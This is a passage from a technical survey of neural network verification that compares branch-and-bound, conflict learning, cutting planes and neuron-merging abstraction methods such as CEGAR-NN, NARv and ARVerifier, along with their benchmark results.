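Reluplex searches directly for a violation. It keeps a current value for every variable, adjusts the values until they satisfy the linear constraints, and then repairs any ReLU whose output does not match its input. On the running example, it might start at x1 = x2 = 0 with outputs of 2 for the sum neuron and 1 for the difference neuron. These values give y = 3 and satisfy the linear constraints, but both outputs should be 0. Raising the sum neuron's input to 2 moves the point to (1, 1), where the difference neuron's input is still 0. Raising that input to 1 can move the point to (1, 0), where the sum neuron's input is only 1 and no longer matches its output. Since no violation exists, the repairs can never succeed. Reluplex therefore splits a neuron into its two phases after repairing that neuron too many times.

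Later tools in this tradition follow DPLL(T), which pairs the DPLL algorithm with a second solver for some theory, such as linear arithmetic. The DPLL algorithm assigns phases to neurons, so a split is a decision, and the theory solver checks whether any allowed input could have those phases and violate the property. If none could, the solver records a conflict clause, which forbids that combination of phases, and tries another. Kaulen and colleagues list NeuralSAT as a verifier of this kind and describe its theory solver as based on abstraction, which places the abstraction in the check rather than in the split.

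Work on Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, uses the same language. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* calls the list of phases fixed so far a "decision trail". Swisa and Katz describe each leaf of the tree as an activation pattern whose satisfiability the verifier has decided.

Integer programming and satisfiability solving together explain most of what a verifier does. Integer programming explains the triangle relaxation and why a verifier can discard a subproblem whose lower bound exceeds the best value found elsewhere. For a yes-or-no query, that best value can start at 0, so the verifier never has to find the true minimum. Satisfiability solving explains why the search can stop at one genuine violation, while a proof has to rule out violations in every branch.

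### No loops, nothing to cover

Lazy abstraction works on programs partly because of covering, which has no counterpart in a plain search tree. In the lock example, the checker stopped when it returned to line 2 with the lock free, because it had already explored that state. In model checking terms, the earlier state covers the later one. Covering lets a finite proof handle a loop that may run any number of times.

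A feed-forward network has no loops, since an input passes through each layer once. A subproblem also cannot cover another on a different branch. The two branches split on some neuron, which is active on one side and inactive on the other, so no input belongs to both.

Termination is also much easier to guarantee for a network. A program with unbounded variables always has another predicate to try, so refinement may never end. A network's possible phase predicates form a finite list that is known before the search begins. Many of the techniques in lazy abstraction handle difficulties that ReLU networks don't have.

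Another difference is that a typical verifier closes a branch and passes nothing from it to the branches still open, as Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*. They conclude that the order of exploration does not affect the running time, but this holds only for a true property, where every leaf has to close and the tree is the same in any order. If the property is false, a lucky order can reach a violation almost at once.

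The lack of sharing is a weaker objection than the lack of covering, because lazy refinement is supposed to be local. The best verifiers also now do share.

### Reusing closed branches

A closed branch establishes a fact: no violation has that combination of phases. Zhou and colleagues turn the fact into a cut, a linear inequality that the verifier can add to every other subproblem. If P is the set of neurons that the branch fixed as active and M the set it fixed as inactive, the cut is

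Σ δ_j (over P) − Σ δ_j (over M) ≤ |P| − 1.

In the running example, closing the branch "sum active, difference inactive" gives the inequality δ_s − δ_d ≤ 0, where δ_s and δ_d are the variables for the sum and difference neurons. Among whole-number values of these variables, only the combination in the closed branch violates this inequality.

A cut like this is useless within the same tree. Every open subproblem lies on a different branch, so it already has the opposite phase for at least one neuron in the cut and satisfies the inequality automatically. Zhou and colleagues' method, BICCOS, avoids this problem in two ways.

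One is to shorten the cut. BICCOS ranks the splits on the closed branch by how much each improved the bound, drops some of the least useful ones, and recomputes the bound. If the proof still works, the shorter list gives a stronger cut. In the example, "difference inactive" alone proves y ≤ 2, so the cut shrinks to δ_d ≥ 1, which means the difference neuron must be active in any violation.

The other is to grow several shallow trees before the main search and share cuts between them. Suppose one tree splits the sum neuron first and reaches "sum active", where the bound is still 3. A second tree splits the difference neuron first, closes the inactive side and produces the cut δ_d ≥ 1. With that cut, the first tree has y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2x1 ≤ 2 and closes the branch without another split. When cuts are shared, order matters even for true properties. BICCOS explores the tree level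 by level because branches that close near the root give shorter cuts.

Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS inside α,β-CROWN. On a set of competition queries called oval22, it proved 26 properties, compared with 20 without cuts and 25 with cuts from a general integer-programming solver. That solver could not handle the larger CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image classifiers, which have between 14.4 and 31.6 million parameters. BICCOS raised the number of proved properties from 119 to 125 on CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet. The biggest improvement was on a smaller CIFAR network trained to resist attacks, where the share of test images proved robust rose from 47.5% to 54.5%. Attacks succeed on enough of those images that the share cannot exceed 65%.

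Satisfiability-based verifiers began reusing failures earlier. Bunel and colleagues note that Reluplex and Planet already analysed conflicts to find infeasible combinations of splits. *DeepCDCL* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) learns conflict clauses asynchronously to reduce the overhead, and reports a significant speed-up in most cases on collision-avoidance networks and MNIST digit classifiers. *PICID* (2025) obtains short clauses from proofs that a subproblem has no solution. It works backwards through each proof and keeps only the splits whose constraints the proof used. BICCOS instead finds unnecessary splits by removing them and trying again.

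A conflict that is useless in its own tree can still help with a different query. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* uses this for tasks that run many similar queries on one network. The paper shows that a conflict stays valid if the new query has the same network and its sets of inputs and unwanted outputs are no larger than before. Marabou stores the conflicts in a satisfiability solver, which can then reject a subproblem or force the phase of another neuron.

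The paper tried this on three tasks:

- **Robustness radius.** The task is to find how far an MNIST image can change before its label might change, by testing one radius after another. Conflicts from larger radii carry over to smaller ones. Average time fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and Marabou finished 185 of 1,000 images instead of 160.
- **Input splitting.** On 491 queries about a controller for docking spacecraft, conflicts passed from each input region to its parts. Average time fell from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.
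- **Explanations.** The task is to find a small set of pixels that fixes the label of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any conflicts that could be reused, and for those the average explanation shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

Most stored conflicts had no effect. In the radius task, Marabou recorded about 107 per image, and they took effect about eight times. Even a few such effects can matter a lot if they occur near the root.

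### Lemmas before the search

All these methods collect facts only after a branch closes, whereas the method in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) collects them in advance. It fixes each unstable neuron in one phase and then in the other, running a fast bounding pass each time. If one phase is impossible, the neuron must have the other. If fixing a neuron's phase forces the phase of a second neuron, the verifier records an implication.

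In Xu and colleagues' example f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the two neurons have the same input, so if one is active the other must be too. Recording this implication rules out the two empty cases on which plain bound propagation failed, so the verifier can prove the property without a linear program.

Before bounding a new subproblem, the verifier uses a satisfiability solver to check the subproblem's phases against the recorded implications. It also uses the implications to shorten conflicts, and probes again once it has settled more phases for the whole query. Davis and Wu added this to two verifiers that already reused closed branches, Marabou with PICID and α,β-CROWN with BICCOS.

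| Verifier | Test set | Properties proved, before / after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marabou | ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 99 / 124 |
| Marabou | MNIST | 102 / 137 |
| Marabou | SafeNLP (language) | 242 / 266 |
| α,β-CROWN | three CIFAR networks | 274 / 279 |
| α,β-CROWN | TinyImageNet | 131 / 135 |

Marabou gained far more than α,β-CROWN did. On one CIFAR network, α,β-CROWN's average number of subproblems fell from 9,096 to 2,652, but its average time to prove a property fell only from 17.9 to 16.1 seconds. A graphics processor probably solves subproblems so quickly that avoiding them saves little time.

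There was also one loss, on SafeNLP, where Marabou found 575 violations instead of 596. Davis and Wu attribute this to chance, because the lemmas slightly change the order of exploration and can move a subproblem that contains a violation later in the queue.

### Visiting likely violations first

Zhang and colleagues' tool, Oliva, decides which subproblem to explore next by estimating how likely each open one is to contain a violation, based on its depth and its bound. A deep subproblem has fewer approximated neurons, so a violation found there is more likely to be genuine. A very negative bound means that the relaxed network breaks the property by a wide margin. One version of Oliva always explores the most promising subproblem. The other, based on simulated annealing, sometimes explores an unpromising one in case the estimate is misleading, but does so less often as the search goes on.

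Across 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing tools on MNIST and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. The advantage was largest for properties that turned out to be false, as expected, since the verifier still has to close every branch to prove a true property.

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later compared Oliva with α,β-CROWN on 500 problems. Oliva found 44 violations and proved 284 properties, while α,β-CROWN found 7 violations and proved 364 properties. The paper shares three authors with the Oliva paper, so bias against Oliva is unlikely to explain its lower number of proofs. But the comparison is between whole tools, so it cannot isolate the effect of the order in which Oliva explores subproblems.

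Ren and colleagues' own method, BMiner, skips subproblems along a path. Each path has a point where the bound first becomes good enough to close the branch, and ordinary branch and bound finds it by adding one split at a time. BMiner fixes several neurons at once, checks whether the branch closes, then searches backwards or forwards for the exact point. Its better version guesses where that point lies by extrapolating from the bounds already computed. On average this took 17% to 29% less time than α,β-CROWN, depending on the network, but in the worst case it took 16.7% more.

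BMiner depends on bounds improving as splits accumulate. Plain bound propagation does not guarantee this, so Ren and colleagues measured how often it happens in α,β-CROWN. Between 96.6% and 99.9% of steps from parent to child left the bound no worse. On one MNIST network, though, more than a quarter of complete paths contained at least one step that made the bound worse.

Ren and colleagues call branch and bound "abstraction refinement" in their introduction and then formulate it as a search through a nearly sorted list, so the two descriptions are evidently compatible. The list is nearly sorted because more splits usually mean a tighter relaxation, as an integer programmer would also expect.

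### Search techniques or shared refinements?

Oliva's ordering is purely search, because it affects when the verifier computes each bound but not the bound's value. BMiner is close to pure search, since it reaches the usual kind of subproblem in fewer steps.

Lookahead implications fit the definition of refinement better. Davis and Wu describe their lemmas as facts about a network over a set of inputs, independent of the query that produced them. This is true of any lemma whose proof did not use the output property. Such a lemma removes false behaviours from the relaxation and keeps all the true ones, which is what refinement means. However, the verifier computes it at the root, before any proof has failed in a particular place, and applies it everywhere, so the refinement is not lazy.

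Cuts and conflict clauses are harder to describe as abstraction refinement. In the running example, the verifier can close the branch where both neurons are active and add the cut δ_s + δ_d ≤ 1. This removes true behaviours of the network, because both neurons are active at some inputs, such as (1, 0.5). The cut is still sound because none of those inputs violates the property. A relaxation with this cut over-approximates the set of violations, but no longer the network itself. This is why *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* has to compare the unwanted outputs of two queries before it reuses a conflict from one in the other. We can still call the cut a refinement of the query, but not of the network.

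Shortened conflicts also restore something like covering, because they let a verifier close a subproblem when an earlier proof from elsewhere in the tree already applies to it. In that respect, a verifier with conflict learning resembles lazy abstraction more than plain branch and bound does, even though conflict learning comes from satisfiability solving.

### When a new name is worth having

Brain, D'Silva and colleagues (2013) make a very similar argument about DPLL(T) itself in *An Abstract Interpretation of DPLL(T)*. They prove that the algorithm works on a product of two abstractions. One is a partial assignment of truth values, and the other is whatever the theory solver tracks. Facts pass between the two until neither yields anything new, and then the solver splits. This looks a lot like a verifier that combines partial phase assignments with linear bounds, although the theories they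 work through are equality and difference logic, not ReLU networks.

Their account also distinguishes splitting from clause learning, which the refinement reading tends to conflate. A split leaves the rules of the analysis unchanged, as in D'Silva and colleagues' account of DPLL, but a learned clause changes them by refining the transformer, the rule the solver uses to draw conclusions from what it has established so far.

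Brain and colleagues expected people to complain that they had merely renamed a known algorithm, and they write that their purpose is "not to trivialise" DPLL(T) by calling it "just abstract interpretation". Haller jokes about the same problem on a slide in *Abstract Conflict Driven Clause Learning* (2012): when researchers in the field ask whether something is an instance of abstract interpretation, they may mean that it has a simple algebraic description, but other people hear that it is a trivial consequence of abstract interpretation.

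The better defence is that the new description led to a different solver. If DPLL(T) is a product of two abstractions, one can ask whether it needs both. Brain and colleagues tested a solver for floating-point arithmetic that splits and learns directly on intervals of numbers. One set of formulas had this form:

(x = 1 or … or x = N) and (y = 1 or … or y = N) and (x + y < 0 or x + y > 2N).

No values satisfy the formula, since x + y must lie between 2 and 2N. Classic DPLL(T) can learn only in terms of statements that appear in the formula, such as x = 3, so it enumerates cases. The interval solver can learn that whole ranges are impossible, and it was much faster. On formulas that needed many splits over intervals, it also beat a version of DPLL(T) that can introduce new statements when it splits. Brain and colleagues chose both sets of formulas to expose the weakness, so the results show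 that it exists but don't measure how often it matters.

The refinement reading of neural network verification needs a result of this kind. An obvious candidate is that splits chosen using spurious counterexamples should be better than splits chosen by scores that ignore them, but this would not settle much by itself, because branching on a fractional variable already uses the failed solution.

If the comparison with abstraction refinement is useful, a verifier should sometimes be able to extract from a failed bound a statement that is not a neuron's phase, such as a linear inequality over several neurons, and use it to finish the proof with fewer splits and in less time. This prediction is more distinctive because lazy abstraction can take new predicates from a failed proof, whereas integer programming and satisfiability solving take their variables from the encoding, which for a ReLU network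 normally means one phase per neuron. Davis and Wu suggest reasoning about linear constraints, rather than phases alone, as future work.

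## The case for abstraction by merging neurons

After a phase split, the verifier still has to work through the full-size network in every case in the tree. Neuron merging shrinks the network by replacing several neurons with one, in a way that makes the smaller network over-approximate the original. An ordinary verifier then checks the smaller network.

The main argument for merging neurons is that worst-case verification time grows exponentially with their number, so removing a third of them could save much more than a third of the time. Merging works with any complete verifier, because the abstraction is itself a ReLU network. It is also the most direct translation of CEGAR, since it merges and separates neurons just as Clarke and colleagues merged and separated the states of their traffic light.

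In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) turned the idea into a tool that later papers call CEGAR-NN. They write the property as N(x) ≤ c, where N(x) is the network's single output. The abstract network N′ must satisfy N′(x) ≥ N(x) for every allowed input x, so proving that N′(x) ≤ c for all these inputs also proves the property for N.

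### Sorting neurons by their effect

Merging two neurons must never lower the output. This is hard to guarantee in an ordinary network, because raising one neuron's value may raise the output along one path and lower it along another. CEGAR-NN therefore first rewrites the network so that each hidden neuron affects the output in only one direction.

The tool first replaces each hidden neuron with two copies, which have the same incoming weights and so the same value. The "pos" copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and the "neg" copy keeps the negative ones. The tool then works backwards from the output and divides the copies again into "inc" and "dec" neurons. The output rises when the value of an inc neuron rises or the value of a dec neuron falls. The output itself counts as inc. A pos copy that feeds only inc neurons is inc, and one that feeds only dec neurons is dec. For neg copies,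 these labels are reversed.

For example, a neuron might have outgoing weights of 2 and −1 to two inc neurons and 4 to a dec neuron. Sorting by sign separates the −1 from the other two weights, and sorting by effect separates the 2 from the 4, so the one neuron becomes three. No neuron needs more than four copies. The rewritten network computes the same function as the original, but it can have up to four times as many hidden neurons.

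### Merging and un-merging

CEGAR-NN can now merge any two neurons in the same layer that share both labels. The merged neuron's incoming weight from each neuron in the previous layer is the larger of the two original weights if the pair is inc, and the smaller if it is dec. Each of its outgoing weights is the sum of the two original weights.

This rule works because the previous layer's ReLU outputs are never negative. Larger weights on non-negative values give a larger sum, so a merged inc neuron's value is at least as large as that of either neuron it replaces. Summing the outgoing weights has the same effect as keeping both neurons and giving each this larger value, which cannot lower the output. The reverse argument applies to dec neurons. If the tool keeps merging until no matching pair is left, every hidden layer shrinks to at most four neurons.

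Elboher and colleagues illustrate the rule with three neurons, all pos and inc, that receive non-negative values x1 and x2.

| Neuron | Weight from x1 | Weight from x2 | Value at (1, 0) | Refinement score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| v1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | 9 |
| v2 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| v3 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 4 |
| all three merged | 4 | −1 | 4 | |

The outgoing weights of v1 and v2 add up to 8, and v3's is 4. Merging v1 and v2 gives 8·ReLU(4x1 − x2) + 4·ReLU(2x1 − 3x2). Merging v3 as well gives 12·ReLU(4x1 − x2).

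Suppose the verifier reports a violation at (1, 0), but the original network behaves correctly there. The tool scores each original neuron to determine which one to separate from the group. For each of the neuron's incoming weights, it multiplies the difference from the merged neuron's weight by the difference between the two neurons' values at the counterexample. The largest product is the neuron's score. For v1, merging raised both the value and the weight on x1 from 1 to 4, so the score is 3 × 3 = 9. Nothing changed for v2, so it scores 0. The score for v3 is 2 × 2 = 4. The tool therefore separates v1 and leaves v2 and v3 merged.

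This score ignores outgoing weights, which also affect how much a separation helps. Separating v1 lowers the output at (1, 0) by three times v1's outgoing weight, while separating v3 lowers it by 8. If v1's outgoing weight were 2, the tool would still choose v1, although separating v3 would lower the output more.

If the tool undoes its merges in a suitable order, each step gives a network whose output lies between the previous abstraction's and the original's. Undoing every merge recovers the original function, which has no spurious counterexamples, so the process always terminates if the verifier is complete. Un-merging a neuron changes the model for every allowed input, while a phase split changes it in only one subproblem, so in this respect neuron merging is closer to the original CEGAR loop than to lazy abstraction.

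### A bad pair and a good pair

The merging rule does not apply to the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2). Both neurons have an outgoing weight of 1, so both are pos and inc, but the rule requires non-negative inputs and theirs can be negative. Merging them anyway would be unsound because the result, 2·ReLU(x1 + x2), is 0 at (1, −1), where the real network outputs 2.

Shifting the inputs repairs this. With u1 = x1 + 1 and u2 = x2 + 1, both inputs range over [0, 2] and the network becomes

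y = ReLU(u1 + u2 − 2) + ReLU(u1 − u2).

The constants −2 and 0 behave like weights on an input that is always 1, so the merged neuron takes the larger one, 0. The result is 2·ReLU(u1 + u2), which reaches 8 when u1 = u2 = 2, although the real output there is 2. The property needs a bound of 2.5, and merging does much worse than interval arithmetic, which gave 4, or the triangles, which gave 3. There is only one merge to undo, so the first refinement returns the original network and the verifier gains nothing from merging.

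Merging does poorly here because x2 raises one neuron and lowers the other. Suppose the second neuron were instead ReLU(x1 + 0.9x2), nearly a duplicate of the first. After the same shift, merging would give 2·ReLU(u1 + u2 − 1.9). Its maximum is 4.2, compared with a true maximum of 3.9, so the single merged neuron would prove that y ≤ 4.5. The triangles would prove this too, without any splits. Merging helps when a proof would otherwise have to split the near-duplicates, because it can replace a hundred of them with one neuron that has two phases.

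However, CEGAR-NN cannot always merge similar neurons. In Xu and colleagues' example f = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), the two neurons are identical, but CEGAR-NN cannot merge them because one raises the output and the other lowers it.

### The first results

Elboher and colleagues tested CEGAR-NN on the 45 ACAS Xu networks for collision avoidance. Each network has 310 neurons, 300 of them hidden, and the rewriting step increases the number of hidden neurons to as many as 1,200. Marabou was both the back-end verifier, which checks the abstract networks, and the baseline. Each query had a 20-hour time limit.

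| Queries | Solved, Marabou / CEGAR-NN | Median time where both succeeded | Average final abstract network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 about distant aircraft | 35 / 58 | 63,671 s / 1,045 s | 385 neurons |
| 900 about robustness | 893 / 805 | 15.07 s / 0.026 s | 104.4 neurons |

Marabou solved many more of the 90 queries with merging than without it, yet the networks that settled them were larger on average than the originals. Merging had removed most but not all of the copies that the rewriting added. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged. On the robustness queries, the abstract networks were a third of the original size and the typical query took almost no time, but Marabou alone solved 88 more queries than it did with merging.

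The tool can also stop merging early, as soon as the abstract network violates the property on one of a set of sample inputs. In that mode it merges the most similar pair first, the one whose largest difference between incoming weights is smallest. Among the three neurons above, that pair is v1 and v3. Merging as far as possible was almost always faster, although Elboher and colleagues had expected stopping early to save refinement rounds. Perhaps Marabou handled very coarse networks so quickly that the extra rounds did not matter.

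Later work casts some doubt on both sets of results. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CLEVEREST*, reran the 90 queries with a three-hour limit. CEGAR-NN solved 41, and on 28 others it wrongly declared an abstract network safe. Developers of Marabou and CEGAR-NN confirmed the fault, which can occur in networks with both very small and very large weights. All 90 properties are true, so the fault gives the right answer without a valid proof, and some of the 58 successes in the original experiment may be due to it.

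Zhao and colleagues also found that almost all of the 900 robustness properties are false. The median of 0.026 seconds therefore mostly measures how fast CEGAR-NN finds a violation, and is weak evidence that small abstract networks make proofs easier.

### Merge or freeze

CEGAR-NN makes the network four times larger before any merging begins, and a single merge can cause large errors. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) addresses both weaknesses with a tool called NARv.

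They sort neurons only into inc and dec. The neuron in their paper with outgoing weights of 2, −1 and 4 then needs two copies instead of three. The inc copy keeps the 2, and the dec copy keeps the −1 and the 4, because lowering the neuron's value raises the output through both of those weights. Merging remains sound without the pos and neg labels, and the network at most doubles in size.

Their second change is an alternative to merging, in which NARv can freeze an inc neuron at its upper bound, or a dec neuron at its lower bound, and add the resulting constant to the next layer. In one of their examples, the real network outputs 5, merging two neurons raises this to 15, and freezing one of them raises it only to 7. On the running example, freezing both neurons gives y ≤ 2 + 2 = 4, which is half the bound from merging but no better than interval arithmetic.

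To build its first abstraction, NARv picks the neuron whose bounds have the lowest midpoint, estimates how much accuracy each available step would lose, and takes the step that would lose the least. It needs to compute the neurons' bounds only once, on the original network. Liu and colleagues prove that these bounds stay safe to use however the tool mixes merging and freezing.

Refinement needs more care, because merges in neighbouring layers interact. Suppose neurons a and b feed neurons c and d, with c = ReLU(a), d = ReLU(b) and output c + d. If merging a with b gives a neuron equal to their maximum, then also merging c with d gives an output of twice that maximum. When a = b = 1, this is 2, which is exact. If only the first merge is then undone, the combined neuron for c and d takes the larger weight from each input, so it computes a + b = 2 and the output becomes 4. Undoing the merge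 has made the model coarser at that point. NARv prevents this with a dependency graph, which records which merges and freezes it must undo before others. Within those limits, it restores the neuron that differs most from its abstraction at the counterexample, repeating this until the counterexample disappears.

Liu and colleagues ran NARv with Marabou and with Planet on robustness queries for two image classifiers, with a limit of ten hours.

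| Back end | Classifier | Queries | Solved alone | Solved with NARv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marabou | MNIST | 100 | 69 | 95 |
| Marabou | CIFAR-10 | 48 | 16 | 34 |
| Planet | MNIST | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Planet | CIFAR-10 | 48 | 1 | 21 |

Planet solved every MNIST query without NARv, but NARv cut its average time by 54% to 78%, depending on the size of the allowed change. The gains came on hard queries, and on the easiest MNIST set NARv increased Marabou's average time from 60 to 100 seconds.

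A direct comparison of NARv and CEGAR-NN used Marabou and 900 ACAS Xu queries at each of four radii. NARv solved at least 881 queries at each radius. CEGAR-NN solved up to 892 at the smallest radius but no more than 327 at the largest. The original networks had 300 hidden neurons. NARv's abstract networks averaged between 210 and 271, while CEGAR-NN's averaged between 684 and 887. In these tests, CEGAR-NN also did better when it stopped merging early, which is the opposite of the original finding.

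### The cost of starting again

Each refinement in CEGAR-NN starts a new search, even though the new network differs from the last by only a neuron or so. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, keep part of the previous search. Suppose Marabou closes the branch in which a merged inc neuron is active, and refinement later separates that neuron into v1 and v2. Then no violation of the refined network can have both v1 and v2 active. If one did, the same input would make the merged neuron active and give the coarser network an output at least as high, so the closed branch would have contained a violation.

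The tool stores this fact as a clause, much like the conflict clauses of satisfiability-based verifiers, and uses it to fix phases in the next search. If the closed branch contained other splits, the tool first checks that the new search has made matching ones. The clause could be stronger, because the merged neuron's input is at least as large as v1's and v2's. In the simple case above, neither neuron can therefore be active in a violation, even when the other is inactive.

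With a two-hour limit, the new version timed out on 102 of 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, compared with 125 for the version without reuse. It was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119. It visited 21.5% fewer search-tree nodes, but the trees were already small, averaging about seven nodes. Recording and checking the clauses took nearly 10% of the running time. The method also requires changes inside Marabou, so it loses one of merging's advantages, which is that it works with any verifier unchanged.

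CLEVEREST reduces the number of searches instead. Early abstractions are so coarse that violations in them can usually be found without a complete verifier. The tool first tries projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that brings the network closer to a violation. If the attack finds a spurious counterexample, the tool refines the network and tries again. It calls Marabou only when the attack fails. It also uses the attack while building the first abstraction, to detect when merging has gone too far.

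CEGAR-NN solved 41 of the 90 queries. Better initial abstractions alone raised that number to 55, and testing between refinements raised it to 62. On the queries both tools solved, CLEVEREST took 2,076 seconds on average, compared with 3,584 for CEGAR-NN. CLEVEREST called Marabou once per query, the minimum for a true property, while CEGAR-NN called it 2.24 times on average.

### Changing the property along with the network

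A merged network's output is always too high, and a verifier can sometimes prove a minimum for the excess. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) uses this minimum to raise the limit on the abstract network's output. Its tool, CEGARETTE, also runs on Marabou.

In their example, one input x between 20 and 21 feeds two neurons with values 10x and x, whose outgoing weights are 3 and 4. The output is 34x, which is at most 714, and the property is that it never exceeds 800. Merging the neurons changes the output to 70x, which is at least 1,400, so every input becomes a spurious counterexample. The merged output exceeds the original by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686. CEGARETTE therefore raises the limit by that amount, to 1,486. The merged network's output is at most 1,470, so it satisfies the new limit.

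Raising the limit this way cannot prove anything new, however. Let l′ be the lower bound on the merged network's output and u the upper bound on the original's. The new limit is c + l′ − u. Since the merged output is never below l′, it can stay within the limit only if

l′ ≤ c + l′ − u, which simplifies to u ≤ c.

So by the time the proof succeeds, the tool has already computed a bound on the original network that proves the property by itself. In the example, 714 is below 800, so merging was unnecessary.

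The measured improvement is nevertheless large. Over four sets of robustness queries, CEGARETTE finished 2,674 and CEGAR-NN finished 1,618, though on one MNIST network CEGARETTE finished fewer, 529 against 595. Cohen and colleagues attribute the gain to the altered property, but the ACAS Xu results suggest that other factors contributed. With interval bounds, CEGARETTE finished 397 of the 900 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as CEGAR-NN, and it reached 851 only with a more precise bounding method. CEGAR-NN also performed unusually poorly in this comparison. It timed out on 501 of the 900 queries, but on only 116 of 900 in the residual reasoning experiments, which used the same time limit and type of processor.

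### Merging similar neurons on a faster verifier

All of these tools relied on Marabou or Planet. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also tested merging neurons before running two faster complete verifiers, α,β-CROWN and VeriNet.

Their tool, ARVerifier, reuses NARv's twofold rewriting but chooses neurons differently. Two neurons count as similar if their ranges overlap, their values agree on sample inputs and merging would change their incoming weights little. The samples come from projected gradient descent, so they lie close to a possible violation and show early when the abstraction has become too coarse. ARVerifier gives priority to later layers when merging and to early layers when refining, because an error in an early layer can grow as it passes through the rest of the network. Its refinement score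 also includes outgoing weights, which CEGAR-NN's leaves out.

The test set had 336 queries on ACAS Xu and three MNIST networks, with a limit of 30 minutes each.

| Back end | Solved, alone / with ARVerifier | Total time, alone / with ARVerifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 316 / 323 | 39,399 s / 34,826 s |
| VeriNet | 302 / 315 | 63,279 s / 51,445 s |
| Marabou | 272 / 288 | 153,893 s / 135,125 s |

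These gains are modest, and those with α,β-CROWN all came from the harder queries on the two deeper MNIST networks. α,β-CROWN was faster alone than with ARVerifier on ACAS Xu, the smallest MNIST network and the easier queries for the middle one. It averaged less than 8 seconds per query on each of these sets, so merging could save little time. At the larger radius on the smallest network, α,β-CROWN averaged 0.31 seconds alone and 3.26 seconds with ARVerifier.

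The abstract networks were not much smaller than the originals either. The deepest MNIST network has 1,536 hidden neurons, and ARVerifier's initial abstraction of it averaged 1,484 at the smaller radius. Rewriting the network had doubled its size, and merging then removed about half of the neurons. The smaller size therefore explains little of the speed-up on this network, unless the remaining neurons were easier to handle.

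The same experiments ran the older merging methods on VeriNet. NARv solved 306 queries in 65,152 seconds and CEGAR-NN solved 301 in 96,826. VeriNet alone had solved 302 in 63,279 seconds. On this back end, then, NARv solved four more queries at a slightly higher total cost, and CEGAR-NN was a clear loss. ARVerifier took 21% less time than NARv. (The paper's figure of 26.64% expresses the saving as a share of ARVerifier's own time.)

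### Merging by bounds, with a proof

Merging makes the final answer depend on the code that builds the abstraction and on its link to the verifier, as well as on the verifier itself. The 28 wrong verdicts from CEGAR-NN illustrate this risk. One safeguard is for the verifier to produce a formal proof that a small independent program can check. A version of Marabou does this, but its proof covers only the network it was given, so a proof about an abstract network applies to the original only if the abstraction is also correct.

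*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) proposes a proof in two parts. Marabou proves that the abstract network satisfies the property, and a separate proof shows that the abstract network over-approximates the original. If the checker accepts both, the property holds for the original network.

The abstraction uses a different kind of merging, which Ladner and Althoff developed for CORA, a toolbox that computes the sets of values a system can reach. CORA groups neurons with similar output bounds and replaces them with the range of their combined contribution to the next layer. In the paper's example, two of the removed neurons always output 0 and a third outputs between 0.09 and 0.11. Their outgoing weights are 1, 1 and −5, so the next layer receives an unknown constant between −0.55 and −0.45 in their place.

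This amounts to freezing neurons from both sides. Because the range includes the lowest and highest possible contributions, it doesn't matter whether a neuron raises or lowers the output, and the network needs no inc and dec copies. The method can start from the original network instead of one with two or four times as many neurons. In the running example, each neuron outputs between 0 and 2, so removing both neurons leaves y between 0 and 4, the same upper bound as freezing.

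Some constants in the abstract network are ranges, so it is no longer an ordinary ReLU network. Marabou can still handle it, either by replacing an equation with two inequalities or by treating the unknown constant as an extra input with its own limits. The independent program checks the abstraction layer by layer, confirming that each range covers the neurons that CORA removed. It can do this in exact arithmetic, which is slower but avoids rounding errors.

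Elboher and colleagues expect smaller networks to give shorter and faster proofs, because the size of a Marabou proof depends heavily on the number of splits. They present the design and its proof rules as work in progress and have not yet measured either effect.

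## Where the predicates come from

In the lock example, the checker had to extract the predicate `new = old` from a proof that a path was impossible. A network verifier only picks phases from a list known before the search begins. Finding good predicates is much of the difficulty in software model checking, so one might object that phases are predicates in name only.

A fixed list alone doesn't justify the objection. Beyer and Löwe's version of lazy abstraction also picks from a fixed list, the variables in the program, and it is still CEGAR because it uses a spurious path to choose which variable to add.

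More importantly, the list of phases is always sufficient, because once the verifier has fixed every phase, it can decide the query by solving a linear program. The predicates that appear in a program's text may not be enough to verify it. The lock function contains the predicate it needs, `new = old`, as a loop condition, but verifying a loop that adds 1 to both `i` and `j` may require the predicate `i = j` even if no line of the program compares them.

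A sufficient list can still lack the best predicate for a particular proof, and input splits give an example of this.

### Cutting the input region

In the running example, y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) with the property y ≤ 2.5, suppose the verifier cuts x1 at 0. On the half with x1 ≤ 0, the value entering each neuron lies in [−2, 1]. The upper line for each is a ≤ (z + 2)/3, and together they give

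y ≤ (2x1 + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3,

so this half closes. On the other half, the values lie in [−1, 2], each line is a ≤ 2(z + 1)/3, and

y ≤ (4x1 + 4)/3 ≤ 8/3,

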